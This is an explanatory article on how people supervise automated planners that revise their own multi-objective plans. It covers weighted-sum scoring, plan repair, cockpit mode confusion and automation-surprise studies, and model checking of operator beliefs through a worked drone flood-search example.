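# Human oversight of automated planners that revise their own multi-objective plans

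## Automated planners, their changing plans and the people who supervise them

An automated planner is software that selects and orders actions to reach goals within limits. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), the field began around 1966 with the need to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. Shakey moved between locations, pushed objects and blocked or unblocked doors, and a program called STRIPS worked out the order of the steps. Later planners have dealt with cargo transport, a NASA deep-space mission and the game of bridge.

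Outside a laboratory, conditions usually change while a plan is running. When a road floods or a battery drains too fast, the planner revises the plan already in force. A person, called the operator, supervises the planner without doing its work and is still accountable for the result.

Human factors researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (UAVs are drones), define it as a person monitoring a complex system and intermittently exercising some control over it through an automated agent. The idea is much older than drone fleets. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) listed such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail, deep-sea manipulators and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that the operator's decisions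 can have very serious consequences, and that doing the job well requires absorbing a lot of information quickly and drawing fairly complex inferences from it.

### What goes into a planner and what comes out

A planner needs a model of the available actions, a description of the current state and a goal. The model lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action can happen) and effects (what becomes true or false afterwards). Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a person in a locked house. Three facts describe the state: whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked. Having the keys is a precondition for unlocking the door. If the goal is to be outside with the keys, then "get the keys, unlock the door, leave" is a plan, because each action's preconditions are met before it happens and the final state satisfies the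 goal.

To find such a sequence, the planner predicts what each action would do and searches the predicted states for a route to the goal (Nau, 2025, *Acting, Planning, and Learning*). The search grows quickly with the size of the problem. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of the single action "load" in a problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. No known method can quickly decide in every case whether a plan even exists. On a large problem, a practical planner therefore examines only some of the possibilities, and the plan it returns may not be the best one.

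Classical planning, the basic form of the method, also rests on the strong assumptions that the planner has complete information about the starting state, that every action has one predictable result, and that nothing except the planner's own actions changes the world. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), a study of language models that write goals in a standard planning notation, still mainly relies on them. Other planners relax these assumptions. According to Nau, a system that acts in a changing environment has to plan continually and leave its plans abstract and partial until it needs the detail.

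An autopilot does a much simpler job than a planner. It holds a target that somebody has set, such as a heading or an altitude, and corrects any drift. Cruise control in a car works the same way, and the driver can check it by comparing the car's speed with the set speed. A supervisor usually has no such number to check a planner against, because the planner chooses the targets itself. It picks where each vehicle goes, and the autopilot then flies the vehicle there.

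Cummings and Mitchell draw drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the drone in the air, the next one handles routes, timing and no-fly zones, and the outermost one manages the mission and the payload. A failure in an inner loop brings down the loops outside it, but an outer loop can fail without bringing down the loops inside it. This matters for oversight because an autopilot can follow a bad route perfectly while every flight instrument reads normal.

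### Objectives and weights: a flood search

In an invented example that illustrates the remaining terms, a team of drones is searching a flooded valley under one operator. The planner has three objectives, which are quantities it tries to raise or lower. Coverage is how much of the flooded area the cameras will pass over. Tracking is how well the drones keep sight of people they have already found. Battery reserve is the charge left on landing. The planner scores each objective from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

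Every drone must also keep enough charge to fly home. This is a hard limit, meaning that no plan may break it, whatever the plan would gain on the objectives. The planner can trade battery reserve for more coverage only above this limit.

Three plans satisfy the limit. Plan A sweeps the whole valley, including long legs over open water. Plan B sends some of the drones to circle over people on rooftops, and plan C keeps the routes short. To choose among them the planner gives each objective a weight, a number saying how much that objective counts against the others, and adds up the weighted scores:

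total = (weight × coverage) + (weight × tracking) + (weight × reserve)

This method is called the weighted sum. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (2023), on assigning tasks to teams of robots, uses the usual convention that no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for tracking and 0.2 for reserve, plan A scores 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.67. This is higher than the scores for B and C, so the drones fly plan A.

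| Plan | Coverage | Tracking | Reserve | Total at the start | Total after a change of weights | Total after wind cuts A's reserve to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.67** | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64 | **0.67** | **0.64** |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Plan A leads on coverage, B on tracking and C on reserve. Each is non-dominated (also called Pareto-optimal), meaning that no other plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) gives the same definition formally. A fourth plan scoring 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70 would be dominated, since C beats it on all three objectives, and there would be no reason to fly it.

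The set of non-dominated plans, the Pareto front, shows the possible compromises. It does not pick one, as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out, so another method is needed, and the weighted sum is among the most common. The same paper warns that weights can be hard to interpret. A weight of 0.5 on coverage reads like "coverage is half of what matters", but it sets an exchange rate, at which 0.10 of coverage is worth 0.25 of battery reserve. An operator who would refuse that trade has the wrong weights, and choosing the right ones is a separate problem. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) explains that some non-dominated plans cannot be produced by any choice of weights.

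### Revising a plan and repairing it

A plan revision is any change the planner makes to a plan already in force. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) formalize this in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*. The original problem has a starting state and a set of goals. When the world changes, the planner faces a new state and possibly new goals, and must solve this new problem subject to whatever constraints the old plan imposes.

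If the old plan places no constraints on the new one, the planner starts afresh. If the planner keeps as much of the old plan as it can, this is called plan repair. Plan stability measures how little the new plan differs from the old. The difference is commonly measured by adding the number of actions removed to the number added. If a revision to a drone plan with 30 legs drops four and adds five, the difference is nine.

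Repairing a plan tends to change much less of it than planning afresh. In 2006 runs by Fox and colleagues on one transport benchmark, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and planning afresh changed 66.0 per cent, in figures quoted by Tewari (2026) in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. Repair was also faster, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). But repair is not always better. Tewari also cites a proof that reusing a plan is, in the worst case, no more efficient than planning from scratch, and a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents in which no fixed strategy performed best throughout.

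For oversight, speed matters less than the number of changes. Talamadupula and colleagues list human supervisors among those to whom a planner may have to explain its changes, and every dropped or added action is one more thing to explain. Tewari's paper, a mathematical model rather than an experiment, assigns a penalty to each changed action because people may have approved the old plan or built on it. If planning afresh takes no effort, the only reason in the model to keep an old plan is that others depend on it.

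A small change to a plan can still cause harm. Talamadupula and colleagues compared action counts with a measure of the commitments a plan creates for other people and machines, and found that neither was a good substitute for the other. In the flood search, a revision might change only one leg out of 30, but a rescue boat might be following that leg.

### Modes

Planners, like most automation, also have modes. A mode is a state that determines what effect a given input or event has. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control whose mute button does nothing to the television while the remote is set to the video recorder. Larger systems have many modes active at once. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes the status of such a system as the list of all the modes active in its parts.

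Andre and Degani also report an incident that happened to Degani. Driving in rain, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he used the accelerator to drive at 60 for about ten miles and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. On a sloping exit ramp, he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over, and he lost control of the car as it entered a junction, which luckily was empty. The switches looked the same whether or not the system was about to resume control. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who perfectly understood the mechanism could not have predicted from the controls what would happen next.

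In standard terminology, the cruise control made an indirect mode change, which is one that the driver did not directly command. The driver was in mode confusion because he believed the automation was in one mode while it was in another.

Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, define a mode as a component of a system with its own objectives, monitoring data and algorithms. By this definition, changing a planner's mode can bring in new weights, and so a new plan, without anyone editing the weights directly.

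### One switch, several causes

Suppose the drones have been flying plan A for twenty minutes. Several then leave their search lines and begin to circle over rooftops because the planner has switched to plan B.

Perhaps someone at the command post moved 0.1 of the weight from coverage to tracking, making the weights 0.4 for coverage, 0.4 for tracking and 0.2 for reserve. Plan A now totals 0.64 and plan B 0.67. Or perhaps the weights are unchanged and a headwind has risen over the open water, where only plan A sends drones. Plan A's reserve score drops from 0.60 to 0.35, its total falls to 0.62, and plan B wins with an unchanged 0.64. The operator's map shows the same routes in both cases, so an operator who sees only the routes cannot tell which change happened.

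Nor are these the only possibilities. A revision can come from any of five places:

- The world has changed, as with the headwind. Another agent can also be responsible, for instance a helicopter that closes off part of the valley.
- The planner's model has changed. Nau notes that deployed systems may need to alter their models, for example after an action has failed. If an engineer loads a corrected table of battery consumption, A's reserve score can fall to 0.35 in still air.
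- The objectives have changed, either in their weights or because somebody has added or removed one.
- The mode has changed. The planner might enter a "person found" mode whenever a camera detects someone, and that mode might carry the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.
- Chance in the search has tipped the result.

Chance can affect which plan the program chooses. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, plans A and B both total exactly 0.655. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every non-dominated point ties at one particular setting of the weights. The objectives do not break such a tie, so the choice may depend on which plan the program reached first, or on a random number. A planner that examines only some of the possibilities before its time runs out can also return different plans from the same inputs.

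Displaying the scores lets the operator distinguish a change of weights from a drop in battery reserve. However, the headwind and the corrected battery table produce the same totals, so the operator cannot tell them apart from the scores, or tell whether a person or a mode change altered the weights. To identify these causes, the operator needs a record of what changed in the planner's inputs and when.

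### What the operator has to know

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) extended a 1989 list of questions that crews raise when they describe incidents with cockpit automation. The questions include what it is doing now, why it did this, what it will do next, and how to stop it. They arise from automation surprises, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback about its activities and future behaviour is weak. A planner that revises its own plans meets the first condition by design.

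The operator of a planner needs to know what it is doing, why, what it will do next, and whether to intervene. The map of routes shows what the planner is doing, at least for the next few minutes. The answers to the other questions depend on what caused the planner to revise its plan.

What the planner does next depends on why it switched plans. If the headwind caused the switch, the drones will return to plan A once the wind eases enough to bring A's reserve score above 0.45, so an operator who has sent a boat crew to search the abandoned area should expect drones to reappear there. If a change of weights caused the switch, calmer air will probably make no difference, because under the new weights A's reserve score would have to rise above 0.75 before the planner chose A again.

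The decision to intervene also depends on knowing why the plan changed. Suppose the operator thinks the unsearched part of the valley is too important to leave and wants to force the drones back to plan A. If the plan changed because the weights changed, the disagreement is about priorities, and plan A is as flyable as it was twenty minutes ago, with a reserve score still at 0.60. If it changed because of a headwind, the same command sends the drones out over open water with a reserve score of 0.35, and they may not have enough charge to get home if the wind keeps rising.

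## Mode confusion and automation surprise in airline cockpits

Airline pilots have supervised flight management systems, which fly a stored plan, since the 1980s. For nearly as long, researchers have recorded how pilots lose track of what these systems are doing. A flight management system does less than a planner like the one that runs the flood search. The crew enters the route, and the system does not use revisable weights to trade objectives against each other. But it calculates parts of the flight path and changes its own modes during the flight, often when nobody has touched a control.

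### How a flight management system follows a plan

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight computer on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots use a keypad with a small screen to enter the plan as a sequence of targets that define the flight path. They then press buttons on a separate mode control panel to engage two modes. Lateral navigation steers the aircraft along the route, and vertical navigation (VNAV) manages the climb and descent. With both engaged, the computer works through the targets in order without further help.

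This suits the cruise, when the plan rarely changes. Near an airport, controllers often give instructions that aren't in the plan, and pilots can then switch to a simpler mode. They dial a heading or an altitude into the mode control panel and engage the mode that captures and holds it. The 737-300 has at least five ways to change altitude.

A mode can change because a pilot selects another one or because the aircraft reaches a target. When a climb ends at the chosen altitude, the system switches to a mode that holds that altitude. The system also changes modes to protect the aircraft. In vertical speed mode, for example, the pilot sets a rate of climb. If the rate is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system stops following that rate and reverts to level change mode, which maintains a safe speed. Both of these automatic switches are indirect mode changes. Short text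 labels on the main flight display, called mode annunciations, show which modes are active.

A setting outside the stored plan can also stop the aircraft from following it. As a safeguard, a programmed descent will not begin unless the pilots have dialled a lower altitude into the mode control panel. If they forget, the aircraft stays at cruising altitude past the planned descent point and slows down, even though the plan on the screen is correct.

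A pilot told Sarter and Woods about a similar case. Controllers had levelled the aircraft off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not correct the cruising altitude stored in the computer. The aircraft did not start down at the displayed descent point, and by the time the crew had worked out why, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the aircraft went down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the speed up to the maximum limit. Every mode worked as its designers intended, but the plan contained an outdated cruising altitude.

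### A turn of a knob near Bangalore

Sarter and Woods trace a crash near Bangalore in 1990 partly to an indirect mode change. The aircraft had a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which sets the engines to idle and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. In this mode the system does not apply the altitude limits stored in the plan. A pilot can engage it deliberately by dialling a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. There is also a less obvious route, and in their account the crew took it by accident:

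1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had set earlier. The system then entered a mode for capturing that altitude, without any command.
2. The pilot dialled a lower altitude, apparently unaware that the aircraft was already so close to the old one.
3. In the capture mode, dialling a lower altitude is enough to engage OPEN DESCENT, with no pull on the knob. The engines went to idle.
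4. Without power, the aircraft could keep its target speed only by descending very fast.
5. The pilot had no reason to expect a mode change and may not have been watching the annunciations closely. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot knew and expected in these steps, but the mode logic does not depend on that inference. If the aircraft had been a little further from the old altitude, the same turn of the knob would not by itself have changed the mode. To predict its effect, the pilot had to know the rule and be aware at that moment that the aircraft had crossed the 200-foot line.

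### What pilots reported, and what they could predict

Sarter and Woods looked for such problems in ordinary flying before they tried to provoke them. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Experience helped with understanding, as about two thirds of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed with the second statement.

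The pilots' written descriptions are more useful than the ratings. Thirty-eight reports concerned how VNAV calculates and flies its path, and in 25 of these the pilots could not picture the path well enough to anticipate or understand what the aircraft did. Another 28 concerned uncommanded mode changes, most often from vertical speed to level change. Fifty-four were about rejected data entries. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at the time, and an entry that one version accepted could fail in another.

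The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews picked up the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many pilots had trouble explaining the system or using it in an unfamiliar situation. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle (the system that sets engine thrust) does during takeoff, but fail to apply that knowledge when a takeoff had to be abandoned.

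The next study tested that gap with twenty pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft and six finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the second pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers built the trip around problems from the earlier reports and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

Just before takeoff, 20 pilots were each asked how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers towards takeoff power, so if the pilot pulls them back, they will advance again unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was merely standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

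| What the researchers asked for | Pilots who managed it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name the two main mode annunciations during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available on landing | 5 |
| Give all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds speed in one type of VNAV descent | 9 |
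| Predict what happens if the climb rate in vertical speed mode is too steep | 9 |

The last row is the protective reversion described earlier, which all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got wrong. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

Most of these failures were wrong answers to questions, and a wrong answer is weaker evidence than a wrong action. Some pilots said later that in a real abandoned takeoff they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. One test did measure whether pilots noticed a change. Late in the approach, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway, which made its indicator disappear from the display. Some pilots took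 several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely.

The pilots also seem to have overrated their own understanding. One of them said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." They had more problems, and more serious ones, than the earlier surveys had led Sarter and Woods to expect, and the difference was greatest among the experienced pilots.

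Mode errors and surprises continued with newer automation. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, observed them in a full simulated mission on the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Pilots also seemed to step in late, or not at all, more often when the system was doing something they did not want. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more tightly connected to each other. In older aircraft, a pilot who had lost track of the mode usually had to press something before any harm followed, but when a system carries out a long sequence by itself, harm can follow because the pilot does nothing.

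### What pilots look at

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded pilots' eye movements to find out whether crews were looking in the wrong place or failing to understand what they saw. Ten captains and ten first officers of the Boeing 747-400 flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. Controllers changed their runway, altitude limits and heading, so that the pilots had to leave the automatic modes and then return to them. At three points the experimenters altered a mode annunciation to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

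The results, published in 2007, showed that both explanations were right some of the time. The pilots watched basic flight parameters much more than the annunciations. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected by hand had actually engaged, and frequently missed automatic changes. In other cases, they did not process an annunciation deeply enough to see what it implied for the aircraft.

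*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 2004 report by Boeing researchers in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of changes to the mode annunciation, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new label. The article does not give the number of pilots studied or how many of the missed changes mattered. Missing the expected switch to altitude hold at the end of a normal climb, for example, has little consequence. The figure shows that a brief highlight does not reliably alert pilots to a change, but it does not measure how often they miss dangerous ones.

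On some aircraft, pilots enter a descent in the same window either as an angle or as a vertical speed, depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods point out that 2.5 degrees and 2,500 feet a minute look almost the same there, although the resulting descents can be very different. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in the angle mode. During one approach the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to sink fast below its intended path. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off the path. Rosenkrans reports 11 out of 12 for what may be the same experiment, and adds that the display had shown each mode change normally.

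Eye tracking alone cannot show whether a pilot knows the mode. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a person can look at an indication without taking it in, or be aware of information without looking directly at it. It recommends adding other measures, such as people's reports and their control inputs. Most of these studies have also covered only one pilot at a time, usually the one flying, whereas an airliner has a second pilot whose job includes monitoring. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded complete Boeing 737 crews for this reason. Results from single pilots do not show how often a colleague would have caught the mistake.

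### What pilots' own reports can show

Surveys and incident reports cover far more flying than a simulator can, but they contain only what somebody noticed. Two reports from 2007 that Rosenkrans describes show how crews tend to notice mode changes. The captain of a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when turbulence from another aircraft's wake disengaged the mode that followed it. Neither pilot noticed until a controller told them to turn back, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In the other case, a first officer wiped the controls of a DC-9 with a wet cloth and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. The crew found out when an alarm sounded, with the aircraft 250 feet too high.

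Neither crew discovered the problem by reading the mode annunciation. This fits Woods and Sarter's observation that crews usually detect a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, not by reading the displays that describe the automation. If the aircraft happens to do what the crew wanted, nobody learns that the mode was wrong and nobody files a report. Self-reports therefore undercount mode confusion by an unknown amount.

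Surveys have other weaknesses as a measure of how often pilots are surprised. Only 15 per cent of the pilots in the 737-300 survey answered, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to respond. Rare situations, such as an abandoned takeoff, hardly appear because most pilots have not met them recently. And a pilot with a mistaken idea of how a mode works will not list it among the modes he fails to understand. Surveys are better at showing what kinds of surprise occur and in which phases of flight. Sarter and Woods used theirs this way, to find problems to build into a simulator.

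Asking pilots to explain a surprise avoids part of the difficulty, because researchers can mark the answers. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19 and 86 per cent of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the event, so no single figure can describe how well pilots understand the automation.

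### Accidents and official reviews

The best documented chain of mode changes in Rosenkrans's article comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The Board found that when the captain set a speed of 320 knots in the autothrottle's window, he may have pulled the selector knob, perhaps without meaning to. The pull would have switched the autothrottle from holding engine power to holding airspeed. As a result, the autopilot, a separate system that had been holding airspeed until then, would have reverted to holding a rate of climb. The engines could not sustain that rate at high altitude, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain it, and the aircraft stalled.

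Investigators of the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 in France found that the crew had unintentionally commanded an abnormally high rate of descent because they believed a different vertical mode was active. According to Rosenkrans, the industry most often cites the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, on this subject. That crash involved a conflict over control as well as a problem of awareness; the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) named conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot as a contributing factor.

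Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. Code7700's *trust verify adjust escape*, a pilot's training page, describes the approach. About ten miles out, the aircraft was some 600 feet above the best descent path, which is normally easy to correct. The airport's instrument landing system was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent with a combination of less automatic modes. One of these was flight level change, which moves the throttles to idle if the aircraft is above the selected altitude. The crew expected the autothrottle to keep the speed safe, as it would have for much of an ordinary flight, but it did not.

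Fatal cases are rare and usually have several causes. Woods and Sarter attribute their rarity to skilled crews, who usually compensate for awkward automation, and to the number of other things that have to go wrong at the same time. The Flight Safety Foundation examined 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and judged that inadequate interaction with automatic flight systems was one causal factor in 20 per cent. Despite the accidents, hardly any pilots wanted to go back to traditional instruments, FlightGlobal reported in the mid-1990s as the FAA was setting up a review of modern cockpits.

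The FAA's Human Factors Team published that review in June 1996. Mumaw used it, along with surveys, simulator studies and accident reports, to conclude that pilots generally use the basic features well, but that some lose track of what they have told the automation to do and sometimes set it up incorrectly. Ten years later, a working group of the US government and the airline industry began updating the review's recommendations. Rosenkrans quotes the group's view that design, training and use had all improved greatly, but that incident reports still showed crews having trouble with the automation. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey from Amsterdam, describes such surprises as a continuing and significant safety concern.

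Most official advice to crews has been about habits. In 1998, the US airlines' trade association recommended that pilots deliberately scan the mode annunciations, and not only after pressing a button, since many modes change without a button press. The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to call out every mode change. The FAA tells pilots to fly the aircraft mentally while the autopilot is engaged, so that they can compare what it does with what they expect. These habits depend on pilots remembering to check a display that usually shows what they expect.

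### Why crews lose track

Woods and Sarter collected designers' explanations of such cases. Many designers said that the equipment had performed as designed and that the crew had behaved erratically. But erratic behaviour should differ from person to person, and in the experiments 16 of 20 pilots left out the same step and 10 of 12 missed the same descent. When most qualified people fail at the same point, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as their training or the equipment.

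Researchers mostly blame weak feedback or faulty mental models, meaning wrong or incomplete ideas of how the automation works. Different experiments directly support each explanation. No display could have shown the pilots before takeoff how the autothrottle would respond to an abandoned takeoff, so their wrong answers show a gap in knowledge. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, pilots could not have predicted the change from their knowledge of the automation, because the experimenter made it secretly. They could detect it only from the instruments, and most did not.

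In practice, each problem makes the other worse. A pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change, and a pilot who never sees the change cannot correct the mistaken idea. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* adds that even a correct mental model is only a framework that the pilot has to keep filling with current information. On the approach to Bangalore, knowing the rule about the altitude knob would not have helped a pilot who did not know how close the aircraft was to the old altitude.

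A third explanation is that airliners have too many modes. The Boeing researchers counted about 25 on a typical airliner, some with complicated rules. Boeing has since proposed a new design with only seven, in which the display shows what the aircraft is doing, such as climbing or turning left, rather than which internal rule is active. The explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the other two, since each extra mode also gives pilots more to learn and another label to read. Rosenkrans reports no error rates for the new design.

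Some surprises are unavoidable in a changing world. No display or training would have stopped the wake turbulence from hitting the 737, and an undetected sensor failure can mislead even a crew that understands its aircraft perfectly. Better feedback would help such a crew notice the failure sooner, but it would not prevent the surprise.

### From modes to whole plans

The cockpit evidence is strongest on how people monitor automation, and those findings should apply reasonably well to planners. Trained professionals watched what the aircraft was doing more than what the automation was set to do, missed changes that the display showed correctly, and overestimated how well they understood the system. Woods and Sarter found similar patterns outside aviation, among doctors using computerized equipment in critical care. In the flood search, an operator would probably watch the drones on the map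 and pay little attention to a label saying that the planner had entered "person found" mode. A log entry or a briefly highlighted label would therefore be weak evidence that the operator knew the mode had changed.

Woods and Sarter argue that people have more to attend to when something goes wrong, so that is the worst time for automation to need their attention as well. This problem probably applies to planners too, because a planner revises most when conditions are changing quickly, which is also when its operator is likely to be busiest.

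Other conclusions about planners rest on analogy with cockpits. An airliner has a fixed set of modes with fixed rules, and a pilot can in principle learn them all. Experienced pilots predicted the switch from vertical speed to level change better than trainees did. A planner can produce a plan that nobody has seen before, so practice may help its operator less. Knowing the active mode would also help the operator less, because the planner can change the entire plan without changing mode.

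The planner's operator has some advantages over a pilot. A revision that sends six drones to new places is easier to see on a map than a change of three letters on a flight display, and the operator may have minutes to respond, where the crew near Bangalore had ten seconds. But the map does not show why the drones moved or whether the new plan is acceptable. In the mode studies, pilots had to say what the automation was doing and what it would do next. They did not have to make these other judgements or compare a rewritten plan with the one it replaced.

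## Finding confusing mode changes before a system is used

The studies of airline pilots found confusing mode changes in aircraft that were already in service. A designer can look for them earlier by comparing how the automation works with how its operator thinks it works. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to make this comparison by computer.

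The method uses state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The analyst writes one state machine for the automation and a second, usually simpler one for the operator's belief about it. Both start in the same state and receive the same events. A program then follows every possible order of events and, if the belief stops matching the automation, prints the events that led to the mismatch.

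Designers usually look for confusing mode changes by having test pilots fly a simulator. Test pilots behave more like airline pilots than a state machine does, but they have time for only a limited number of flights, which cover a small fraction of what a pilot and the automation could do together. The program uses the state machine as a simplified pilot and can try everything the two could do together in the model. Rushby writes that in computer hardware and communication protocols, a complete search of a simplified model generally detects more problems than partial testing of the real system. He recommends using the method in addition to experiments with people.

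### A worked example with three modes

Suppose the planner in the flood search runs each drone in one of three modes. In "search" the drone flies its search lines, in "track" it circles over a person the camera has found, and in "return" it flies home and lands. The operator has two buttons, "resume search" and "recall". A low battery requires no change of mode during a search, because search routes always end at the base. Circling has no planned end, so the drone switches from "track" to "return" when its battery is low, and the display does not announce the change.

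This is the automation's table. Each cell gives the next mode.

| Mode now | Camera finds a person | "Resume search" pressed | "Recall" pressed | Battery runs low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | track | search | return | search |
| track | track | search | return | **return** |
| return | return | return | return | return |

The operator believes that a drone circles over a person until somebody presses a button:

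| Believed mode now | Camera finds a person | "Resume search" pressed | "Recall" pressed | Battery runs low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | track | search | return | search |
| track | track | search | return | **track** |
| return | return | return | return | return |

The tables differ in one cell. An analyst can check whether a drone can reach that cell by starting both machines in "search" and trying each event. A detection moves both to "track", a recall moves both to "return", and the other two events leave both in "search", so no single event puts them in different modes. From "track", a low battery sends the drone home while the operator still believes it is circling. The shortest sequence that leaves the operator wrong about the drone's mode is therefore the camera finding a person, then the battery running low.

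There are nine possible pairings of the drone's actual mode and the mode the operator believes it is in. Five can occur, and in two of those the operator is wrong. One is the pairing just described. The other occurs when the operator presses "resume search" while the drone is flying home. The drone ignores the command, but the operator believes it has gone back to its search lines, and part of the valley goes unsearched.

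A designer could have the system announce the change. If the operator takes in the message, the believed mode also becomes "return" and the tables match. If the analyst allows for a missed message, the same two events make the tables differ again. A label that stays on the screen is safer than a brief alert, because an operator who missed the change can still read the label before pressing a button.

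Requiring consent also makes the tables match, since the drone leaves only when the operator approves. But a busy operator may not answer, and the drone would then circle until it had too little charge to get home, which breaks the hard limit. The designer could add a time limit after which the drone leaves anyway. An operator who missed the request would then still be surprised, but one event later, when the time runs out after the camera has found a person and the battery has run low.

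The designer could instead remove the "track" mode. A detection would then add a period of circling to the search route, with a fixed end and enough charge left for the flight home. Only "search" and "return" would remain, and the mode tables would match. The drone's departure from the rooftop could still surprise the operator, but the tables would not show this because the departure would be a step in the plan rather than a mode change. For this planner, a lasting announcement is the best of the three repairs because it protects the battery whether or not anyone responds and keeps the departure visible.

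### A climb that did not stop

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in the altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Soon after the plane passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a separate mode for levelling off and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster.

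Moments earlier, the same action would have changed only the rate of climb, but this time it cancelled the levelling-off mode, so nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the climb had no limit was that a window on the display had gone blank.

Rushby's simplified model of the autopilot had four modes, a flag for whether capture was armed, and six events. Four events were pilot actions, and the other two were the aircraft nearing and reaching the chosen altitude. Rushby represented the pilot's belief as a single yes-or-no value for whether capture was on, which stayed "yes" until the aircraft reached the altitude or the pilot switched capture off. The search program Murφ took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that led to the incident, in which the pilot arms capture, the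 aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

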